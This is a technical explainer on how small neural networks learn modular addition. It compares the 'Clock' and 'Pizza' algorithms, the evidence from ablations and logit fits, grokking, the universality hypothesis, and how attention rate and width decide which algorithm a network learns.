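# The Clock and the Pizza: how neural networks learn modular addition, and whether they all learn it the same way

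## What was known about how networks learn modular addition?

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, p is 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 mod 12. Small neural networks can learn this operation from examples. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers it computes with, until its answers are correct, but nobody programs the procedure it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out that procedure from the trained network's internal numbers. Researchers use modular addition as a test case because the networks are tiny and they can check every possible input.

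Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the inner workings of a network trained on modular addition and found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named that algorithm the Clock and reported that some very similar networks use another one, the Pizza. Researchers have since disagreed about whether these are two different algorithms, and about how far findings from one network apply to others.

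### The network

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the design behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it outputs the answer at the position of the equals sign.

The network first looks up an embedding for each input, a vector of 128 learned numbers. Attention then brings information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each of the four attention heads computes a weight for a and a weight for b, which add up to almost exactly 1, and passes on a mixture of the two embeddings in those proportions. In an ordinary transformer, these weights change with the inputs. Next, each of the 512 neurons in the ReLU layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), computes a weighted sum of the numbers reaching it and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Finally, a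 linear map turns the neurons' outputs into logits, one score for each candidate answer c from 0 to p − 1, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on algorithmic tasks and saw performance on unseen examples rise from chance to perfect long after the networks had fitted their training examples. They called this grokking, and found that smaller training sets need more training before it happens. For most of such a run, the network appears to be overfitting, since it has memorised the training pairs but fails on all others. Its loss, the error score that training reduces, is higher on unseen pairs than a uniform guess would give because, as Nanda explained on the podcast AXRP (2023), nothing in the training data rewards it for being unsure. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*,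 induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what happens inside the network during the long plateau. They set p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and kept 70% of the pairs for testing. They trained the network on the other 30% for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be small. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for around 10,000 epochs before rising to nearly 100%.

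### The Clock

To understand that jump, they first had to work out what the trained network computes. The network represents numbers as angles and computes the answer in three steps.

**Step 1 puts each number on a circle.** The embedding maps a to the point (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)), where w_k = 2πk/p, and does the same for b. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. On an everyday clock p = 12 and k = 1, so neighbours are 30° apart. With k = 5 they would be 150° apart, and the twelve numbers would fill the same twelve positions in a different order. This step is easy because the embedding is a lookup table, which can store any values equally well. The network only has to store sine and cosine values at 113 points, rather than learn the functions in general.

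**Step 2: add the angles.** The network holds coordinates, so it cannot simply add two angles. It has to get the coordinates of the sum from the coordinates of the parts, which the school identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y) allow:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here x = w_k a is the angle of a, and y = w_k b is the angle of b. Every term on the right therefore multiplies a function of a by a function of b. No separate step is needed to take the remainder, because an angle that passes 360° starts again from zero.

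**Step 3: score every candidate.** For each c the network computes

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

which amounts to turning back by the angle of c and checking how close that comes to the starting point. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The values cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that sit in the weights, so this step is linear. The final logit is a weighted sum of these cosines over a handful of frequencies.

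For example, to compute 8 + 6 mod 12, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. In coordinates, 8 is (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and the second gives (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866, so the result is (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60°. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score cos 30° = 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

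A gap between 1 and 0.866 is large enough to pick out the right answer. With 113 numbers on the circle the gap almost disappears, so one frequency isn't enough. At k = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 it scores −0.990, so its two cosines add to nearly 0, while the right answer's add to 2. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but −0.65 at k = 52. Each added frequency gives low scores to some wrong candidates that score high at the others.

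### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They called these five the key frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits (one for each combination of a, b and c). For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

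A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the ablations are stronger evidence. An ablation removes part of a network's computation and measures the effect. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the part of the logits that the proposed algorithm didn't account for was mostly noise. If the network uses this algorithm, only ten directions in the space of neuron outputs should matter, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

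Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could track them through the training run with two measures. Restricted loss is the error when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. Up to about epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell together with ordinary training loss, because the network was memorising and the key frequencies played no part. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network built the Clock. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test loss collapsed by about epoch 14,000. The apparently sudden generalisation was therefore the last stage of a gradual process. Without weight decay or some other regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated solutions), these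 networks did not grok. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a newer analysis of two-layer networks, also describes grokking as three stages, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final solution does not need.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points, or seeds, and found the same algorithm each time, but with different frequencies. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, frequencies compete within each neuron, and their initial strength and phase decide the winner, which would explain why the choice looks arbitrary. Sparse embeddings also appear in networks without attention. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found 98.5% of the embedding's energy in five frequencies in a grokked transformer and about 75% in plain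 MLPs, though that comparison rests on a single seed. It also bears only on step 1, because a circular embedding doesn't show what the network does with the two points.

### Which layers do the multiplying

Step 2 is the hard step, because it needs products and a ReLU neuron can only clip a sum. In their main text, Nanda and colleagues credit "the attention and MLP layers" jointly with computing cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)). Their appendix explains how attention can supply the products. An attention head multiplies the content it carries by a weight, and when both depend on the inputs, the result contains products. They found that each head's weight on a is close to one half plus a small wave, built from cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b) and the matching difference of sines. Two of the four heads carry content of that same frequency, so multiplying out gives terms such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k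 b), as the identities require. The other two heads carry nearly identical content with weights that sum to 1, so their waves cancel and they only make the embedding larger.

The two multiplying heads work at frequencies 35 and 52. If that account is right, attention supplies products for two of the five key frequencies, and the ReLU layer must produce those for 14, 41 and 42 by itself, at least approximately. Nanda's summary on AXRP is similar. He says the neurons multiply and attention does "a bit of computation, which isn't that important". Zhong and colleagues instead call attention's ability to multiply crucial to the Clock, which led them to ask what a network does when its attention weights cannot vary. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), who adapted the same network in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* to study how language models generalise across languages, again attribute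 the multiplication to both layers. The later argument over whether the Clock and the Pizza are distinct depends on which layers can multiply, because a network without working attention could still run the Clock if its ReLU layer approximated the products well enough.

### The universality hypothesis

Nanda spent more than a week studying the weights before seeing the algorithm, and another week or two refining the account. That is a lot of work to understand a network that adds two numbers, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how far the finding applies to other networks.

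*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as the universality hypothesis. Features are directions in a layer's activity that respond to something identifiable, and circuits are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. The researchers had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image-recognition networks of different design, but they acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They suggested that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope those stop changing every year. The field therefore has a reason to want the hypothesis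 to be true, which is a reason to be careful with the evidence.

Modular addition allows a stricter test because researchers can compare whole algorithms. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles, but that each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

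They tested both on groups. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition mod 113 form one, and the 120 ways of reordering five objects form another. Matrices can represent the elements of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements, and a group usually has several such representations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks embed a and b as matrices, multiply them, and score each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and summing the diagonal entries. That sum is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. The Clock is thus a special case of this method, in which each frequency corresponds to a representation.

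Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and MLPs on seven groups, with four seeds each. They found that every network fitted the proposed family of circuits, though later work on permutation groups disputed this reading and argued for circuits built on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. The networks varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Across 50 seeds on the group of reorderings of five objects, networks most often learned two particular representations, sometimes learned others as well, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. Networks did not reliably prefer simpler representations, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers took these results as compelling evidence for weak universality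 and against strong universality, and concluded that reverse engineering a single network is not enough to understand others.

The definitions have since become slightly more precise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring computational patterns that models implement, even where their internal representations differ. They define strong universality as convergence of the representations themselves towards a shared canonical form. They consider the strong form less well supported because the case for it usually rests on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. Their survey lists the work of Nanda and colleagues among the evidence for the weak form.

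Under that wording, if networks trained from different seeds use different frequencies, that is evidence against only the strong form. A network that solved the task without adding angles would also be evidence against the weak form, and Zhong and colleagues reported finding such networks.

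## How does the Pizza algorithm work, and what shows that a network uses it?

The Clock has to multiply a's coordinates by b's, and in an ordinary transformer attention can do some of this multiplication. Zhong and colleagues studied what a network learns without that ability. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. Both are the same size as the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but they take only a and b as input, without an equals sign. Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed every attention weight at 1, so attention can do little more than add the two embeddings. They trained both models on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for 20,000 epochs with strong weight decay, and both reached perfect accuracy.

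Both models also place the numbers on circles, as in step 1 of the Clock. They differ in what they then do with the two points.

### Reading the answer from the midpoint

Half the sum of two points is the point midway between them. For two points on a circle, the school identities for cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y give its position:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

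Here E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. The bracket on the right is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front is between −1 and 1 and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre, with a negative value moving the midpoint to the opposite side. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, and its position along that line depends only on a − b.

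On the 12-hour dial, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The numbers 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, so their midpoint is at 210°, 0.866 from the centre. For 1 + 1, both points are at 30°, and so is their midpoint. The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of the same line through the centre, and every other pair that adds up to 2 also has its midpoint on that line. Each answer has its own line. The points closest to a given line fill two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name Pizza comes from.

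The network doubles the line's angle to get the answer. Twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60°, the position of 2. Both ends of the line give the same answer because they are half a turn apart, and doubling makes that a full turn.

Exact doubling would require squares, since cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t. Absolute values do almost as well:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. A ReLU layer can produce absolute values exactly with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), then |x| − |y| approximates the horizontal coordinate of the doubled point, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 approximates the vertical one. The network then compares the doubled point with the position of each candidate c, just as the Clock does. The resulting logit is approximately

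|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which the doubling leaves unchanged.

For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433). The two differences of absolute values are 0.317 and 0.612, which give a point at about 63° instead of the exact 60°. Candidate 2 scores 0.69, candidate 3 scores 0.61 and candidate 1 scores 0.58, so the approximation still picks the right answer, 2. The calculation never multiplies a function of a by a function of b.

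A more direct way to use the midpoint is to take the absolute value of its dot product with a unit vector at half the angle of c. Zhong and colleagues note that networks do not commonly do this, and that it would produce a different pattern of logits.

### Opposite pairs

The method fails when a and b lie opposite each other. On the dial, 10 + 4 is also 2, but 10 is at 300° and 4 is at 120°, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are also at the centre, although these pairs have different sums. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are so nearly opposite that noise easily obscures the midpoint's direction.

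A circle contributes little to the logits when two inputs are nearly opposite on it, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several circles with different frequencies largely fixes this, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model A mainly uses frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs 26 apart, the midpoint on the first circle is only 0.03 from the centre, so that circle contributes almost nothing. The midpoints on the other two circles are 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, and those circles still favour the right answer. Extra frequencies therefore have one more use in the Pizza than in the Clock, because they cover the pairs that each circle misses.

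Model A contains a second repair. Each of its three circles has what Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza, a circle with twice the frequency. On the dial, doubling the frequency puts both 10 and 4 at 240°, so the pair that was opposite now coincides, and its midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. The direction of that midpoint is exactly opposite to 60°, the position of the answer, so the output weights only have to reverse its sign. The logit from an accompanying circle is

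−cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where w_k still belongs to the main circle. This step needs no absolute values, because on a circle of double frequency the midpoint already lies on the line at the full summed angle. The price is that the accompanying circle gives the wrong sign where the main circle is strongest. For 1 + 1 it counts against 2, so it can only help if its weight is smaller than the main circle's.

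In the trained Model A, these extra circles contribute little to accuracy. Removing them lowers it from 100% to 99.7%, and using them alone gives only 16.7%. They seem to matter a little more early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to cover the opposite pairs, and that weight decay later reduces their influence, though they remain visible in the embedding.

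### The evidence from Model A

In both formulas, the factor cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is 1 for the right answer. The correct logit should therefore be the same for every pair in a Clock, but rise and fall with a − b in a Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues arranged the correct logits by a − b and a + b, Model A's were nearly constant for any given difference and varied strongly between differences. Model B's showed no such pattern. The models also differ in how their logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings, and the researchers used this as one of two measures to sort larger numbers of networks.

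The Clock and the Pizza then tests one circle at a time through "circle isolation", which keeps only two principal components of the embeddings (the directions along which the embeddings vary most). With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, compared with under 2% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the weakness for opposite pairs. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%.

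The 91.4% seems inconsistent with the 99.7% that Model A kept without its accompanying circles, since in both cases a network relies on its three main circles. The figures probably differ because the 99.7% comes from deleting only the accompanying circles, while the 91.4% comes from deleting everything outside the first six components.

Model B did not behave entirely as expected either. After isolation, its correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the deletion leaves the first two steps of the Clock almost intact but disrupts the step that scores candidates.

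With each of Model A's main circles isolated, they also compared all 205,379 logits with both formulas:

| Frequency of the isolated circle | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The 75% is roughly what a pure Pizza would produce, so it is not partial support for the Clock. The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, and across all combinations of a, b and c they correlate at 0.90. Logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly would therefore reach about 80% when scored with the Clock's. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) got 81% when they fitted artificial Pizza logits with Clock terms, and 81% again when they fitted an artificial Clock with Pizza terms. They conclude that explained variance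 alone cannot distinguish the two, and suggest measuring how much the Pizza terms add to a fit that already contains the Clock's. For an artificial Pizza they add 19 percentage points. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained, which have no attention and read a and b through separate weights, they added at most 0.12 percentage points. The 99% in the table is better evidence for the Pizza, because a Clock would score only about 80% on the Pizza formula.

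The Pizza algorithm does not depend on absolute values. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the sines and cosines of a and b that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2). A ReLU layer that receives only the sum of the two embeddings inherits that factor, however it then computes the answer. They therefore define the Pizza by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular circuit. This definition makes the algorithm easy to detect but does not specify what the neurons do.

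### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one relative of Model A, a network without attention that adds the embeddings and passes them through two ReLU layers. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100%. For one circle, the computation used 44 neurons in the first layer. For an input point at angle t, the weighted sum of those neurons' outputs was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave in the doubled angle. This confirmed that the layer doubles the angle, but 44 sets of coefficients hardly explain why it does.

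Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the regularity behind such coefficients. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention, again with p = 59, and studied one closely. Almost every neuron in that network works mainly at a single frequency. Each of these neurons has an input phase φ, which determines the midpoint direction it responds to most strongly, and an output phase, which determines the candidate whose score it raises most. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

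On the dial, a neuron that responds most to midpoints at 30° therefore gives its largest boost to the candidate at 60°. A neuron tuned to 210° boosts the same candidate, since twice 210° is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. A single neuron identifies the answer only roughly, because it is active for every midpoint within 90° of its preferred direction and always boosts the same candidate most. When the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, these errors cancel, and the total boost is largest for the candidate at twice the midpoint's angle.

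Yip and colleagues make this precise by imagining infinitely many neurons, one for each phase. The sum over neurons then becomes an integral with an exact solution:

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. A real network has a finite number of neurons, and each acts like one rectangle in the school method of estimating the area under a curve. Its phase fixes where the rectangle's height is measured, and its weights fix the width. In the network they studied, the error from using rectangles was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

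They also proved upper limits on this error, ranging from 48% to 70%, from the weights alone, without running every pair of inputs through the layer. A limit below 100% shows that the description captures something real about the weights, but the gap between 5% and 70% is large. The proof treats the curve as if it were as steep everywhere as it is at its steepest point, and it ignores how errors in neighbouring regions offset each other. It also covers only the main part of the ReLU layer's calculation, not the whole network.

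The pattern is common but not universal among the 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output. Of these networks, 78 showed the doubled phase clearly at every key frequency, and 54 passed a test for evenly spread phases. The rectangle error was below 10% for 295 of the 358 circles in these 100 networks.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also reports doubled phases in a simpler design, two-layer ReLU networks without attention, trained on all pairs mod 23. With 512 neurons, each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, the phases are spread evenly, and the neurons together cover all 11 frequencies. The researchers describe the result as majority voting. Each neuron's contribution contains the wanted term cos(w_k(a + b − c)) and other terms that depend on that neuron's own phase. When the contributions of a balanced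 group of neurons are added, the other terms cancel and the wanted term remains.

To test which part of the ReLU matters, they also replaced the activation function after training. A ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an absolute value part, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The network kept 100% accuracy with only the absolute value, but fell to about 4% with only the linear part, which is what random guessing among 23 answers would give.

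For their theoretical analysis, the researchers replaced the ReLU with squaring, which turns the Pizza's distance factor into cos²(w_k(a − b)/2). Even a perfectly balanced network then retains some of the earlier weakness, because its logits have false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8 mod 23, the logits peak at the correct answer, 11, with peaks half as high at 6 and 16. Larger weights widen the gap between the correct logit and the others.

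### Why a Pizza's logits can look like a Clock's

Yip and colleagues gave their main network constant attention so that it would learn the Pizza algorithm. Yet the Clock formula fit the network's complete logits better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the Pizza formula. Splitting the ReLU into an absolute-value half and a linear half explains why. The logits from the absolute-value half fit the Pizza formula better, at 99% against 85% for the Clock formula. The linear half adds a correction that brings the complete logits closer to the Clock formula.

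The straight-line half cannot double an angle, but most neurons also carry a weaker secondary frequency, which is usually twice their main one. Neurons that work at frequency 12, for example, also respond a little to 24. The straight-line half passes this component on to the logits, where it contributes a multiple of −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the formula of the accompanying pizza. The factor −cos(w_k(a − b)) is largest for opposite pairs and negative for close ones, so it raises the Pizza's low points and lowers its high ones. If the accompanying pizza has a weight of 0.42, the combined factor that depends on a − b stays between 0.42 and 0.72, whereas in a bare Pizza it runs from 0 to 1. The combined logits then depend so little on a − b that they resemble a Clock's.

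Zhong and colleagues found that the doubled frequencies hardly mattered in Model A. The difference may come from training, since Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay removes the accompanying circles. If so, networks trained with so little of it should keep them. Circle isolation also deletes the doubled frequency before any formula is fitted, which helps the Pizza formula reach 99%.

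Logits that fit the Clock formula are therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies its inputs. The networks that Yip and colleagues studied average their inputs and still produce such logits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports the Pizza's disc of midpoints even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock.

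## What decides which algorithm a network learns?

Model A had constant attention and learned a Pizza, while Model B had ordinary attention and learned a Clock. Two networks are too few to show that attention made the difference, so Zhong and colleagues trained many more, with designs ranging from Model A's to Model B's. Because taking each network apart by hand was impractical, they classified the networks with two measures, one based on how the logits respond to the embeddings and the other on the pattern in the correct logits.

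### Gradient symmetricity

A gradient lists how strongly an output responds to a small change in each coordinate of an input. Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's gradients for the two embeddings:

s = average of sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

Q_abc is the logit of candidate c for the inputs a and b, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average is over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

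If a network uses only the sum E_a + E_b, a small change to E_a has the same effect as an identical change to E_b. The two gradients are therefore equal and the measure is 1, whatever the network computes from the sum. This is true of the Pizza, which works from the midpoint, or half the sum.

The Clock multiplies coordinates. On a single circle, with E_a = (a_x, a_y) and the same notation for b and c, its logit is

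(a_x b_x − a_y b_y) c_x + (a_x b_y + a_y b_x) c_y

and its gradients are

for E_a: (b_x c_x + b_y c_y, b_x c_y − b_y c_x)

for E_b: (a_x c_x + a_y c_y, a_x c_y − a_y c_x)

The gradient with respect to a depends on the position of b, and the gradient with respect to b depends on the position of a. The angle between these two gradients equals the angle between a and b on the circle, so their cosine similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)). On the 12-hour dial, the similarity is 0.5 for 8 and 6, which are 60° apart, 1 for 1 and 1, which are at the same point, and −1 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. The average over all pairs is 0.

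Model A scores 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A probably falls just short of 100% because a skip connection carries b's embedding past the attention layer, so the later layers receive slightly more than the sum. Model B's score is far below a Pizza's but well above the 0 of an exact Clock. This may be because attention supplies products for only some of Model B's frequencies, as it seems to in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

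### Distance irrelevance

The other measure asks whether the correct logit depends on the difference between the inputs:

q = (average over all differences d of the standard deviation of correct logits among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of all correct logits)

In the Pizza's formula, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the numerator and q are both 0. A q near 1 means that the correct logit varies as much among pairs with the same difference as it does among all pairs. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock.

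The ratio q measures what share of the variation follows a − b and ignores how large the variation is. In an exact Clock, all correct logits are equal, so q is zero divided by zero. For a trained Clock, q therefore describes the noise around a constant.

When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza, and gradient symmetricity only to rule out the Clock. In their experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, but a network can have symmetric gradients without its logits showing the Pizza's pattern. Symmetric gradients also rule out the Clock only if "Clock" means a procedure that multiplies separate coordinates. They are compatible with logits that look like a Clock's, which Yip and colleagues found in a network with constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues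 later recomputed both measures and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from networks with ordinary attention.

### Varying attention and width

To move gradually from Model A to Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α. In each head they replaced the matrix of attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 0 every weight is 1, as in Model A, and at α = 1 attention is ordinary, as in Model B. In between, each weight can vary only from 1 − α to 1. With α = 0.3, for example, a head can lower its weight on an input to 0.7 but no further.

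"The Clock and the Pizza" reports three sets of experiments, with α drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each run. The first used one-layer transformers of width 128, where width is the number of coordinates in an embedding. The second also varied the width, from 32 to 512. The third used two to four layers at width 128. Training followed the recipe for Models A and B. Most runs ended with 100% accuracy on the pairs kept for testing, and the rest were discarded.

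At width 128, one-layer networks with low attention rates were mostly Pizzas and those with high rates mostly Clocks, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks the transition came at a higher attention rate. The researchers drew the boundary by logistic regression, labelling runs by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. They describe the boundary as almost linear, but the fitted line is not evidence of this, because ordinary logistic regression always draws a straight line. Their 0.6 cut-off is also looser than the 0.4 they give as the upper end for a typical Pizza.

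Because α and the width were set at random, their link to the two measures probably isn't explained by some other choice. The result at α = 0 is nearly guaranteed, though, because the later layers receive little besides the sum of the embeddings, which forces gradient symmetricity close to 1. The more informative finding is that networks whose attention could vary somewhat still learned the Pizza algorithm, up to a value of α that depended on their width.

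Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the outcome depends on the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. In their explanation, a high attention rate favours the Clock because it makes attention more prominent. Greater width favours the Pizza because it makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

The experiment did not measure relative strength separately. It also changed several things at once, because a network of width d had d-dimensional embeddings, 4d neurons and four heads of about d/4 dimensions each. Any of these could move the boundary. One way is by changing the number of circles, since a Pizza benefits from extra circles to cover opposite pairs. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that networks with larger embeddings kept more circles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues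 (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks with more neurons learned fewer frequencies. Zhong and colleagues increased both embedding size and neuron count when they widened a network, so the net effect on the number of circles is unclear.

The shift still appeared after small changes to the design, whether replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smoother alternative, adding an equals sign to the input, or using a separate embedding table for each of the two inputs.

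### Pizzas in networks with ordinary attention

If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this at width 1,024 and α = 1. After several tries, they obtained a network with circular embeddings, a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, slightly more Pizza-like than Model A on both measures. The result fits the trend and shows that networks with ordinary attention can learn the Clock but don't always do so. The need for several tries suggests that the random starting point matters too. It does affect which frequencies a network keeps. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, a frequency's strength in the initial random embedding correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived training, and raising that strength far above the rest made the frequency survive almost every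 time.

The algorithm can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, the correct logits showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, which gradually disappeared. This may be because a new network's attention weights start out nearly equal, so attention does little more than average the embeddings until training makes the weights depend on the inputs. If so, some networks near the boundary may still be changing from one algorithm to the other when training stops.

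Some networks may combine the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues call the transition between them sharp in their introduction, but later describe it as continuous and suggest that a network in the middle could run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. McCracken and colleagues cite this combination as an experimental result, but the evidence is weaker than that because both measures describe the network as a whole. An intermediate value could also occur if each circle used something between the two algorithms.

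### Adding or concatenating the embeddings

In a further experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained four simple designs with no attention and 256-dimensional embeddings, called Models α to δ. The α in Model α does not refer to the attention rate.

| Model | How the embeddings enter | ReLU layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Added | 1 | Less Pizza-like than β and γ |
| β | Added | 2 | Lower distance irrelevance and more circular embeddings than α |
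| γ | Each passed through the same linear layer, then added | 2 | Very similar to β |
| δ | Concatenated (placed side by side) | 1 | Very high distance irrelevance, embeddings more often non-circular |

β and γ are similar, as expected, because passing two vectors through the same linear layer and adding the results is the same as adding the vectors first, apart from a constant. The large gap between α and δ is more informative, since both have a single ReLU layer and no attention.

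When a network adds the embeddings of a and b, its neurons respond only to their midpoint, but when it concatenates them, each neuron has separate weights for a and b and can respond to the two positions independently. Zhong and colleagues found that the correct logits of one circular Model δ resembled a Clock's but did not quite match them. The networks of Sager and colleagues, which have a similar design, also contained almost no Pizza component. A network can therefore avoid the Pizza without attention, so the balance between attention and linear layers is at best part of the explanation.

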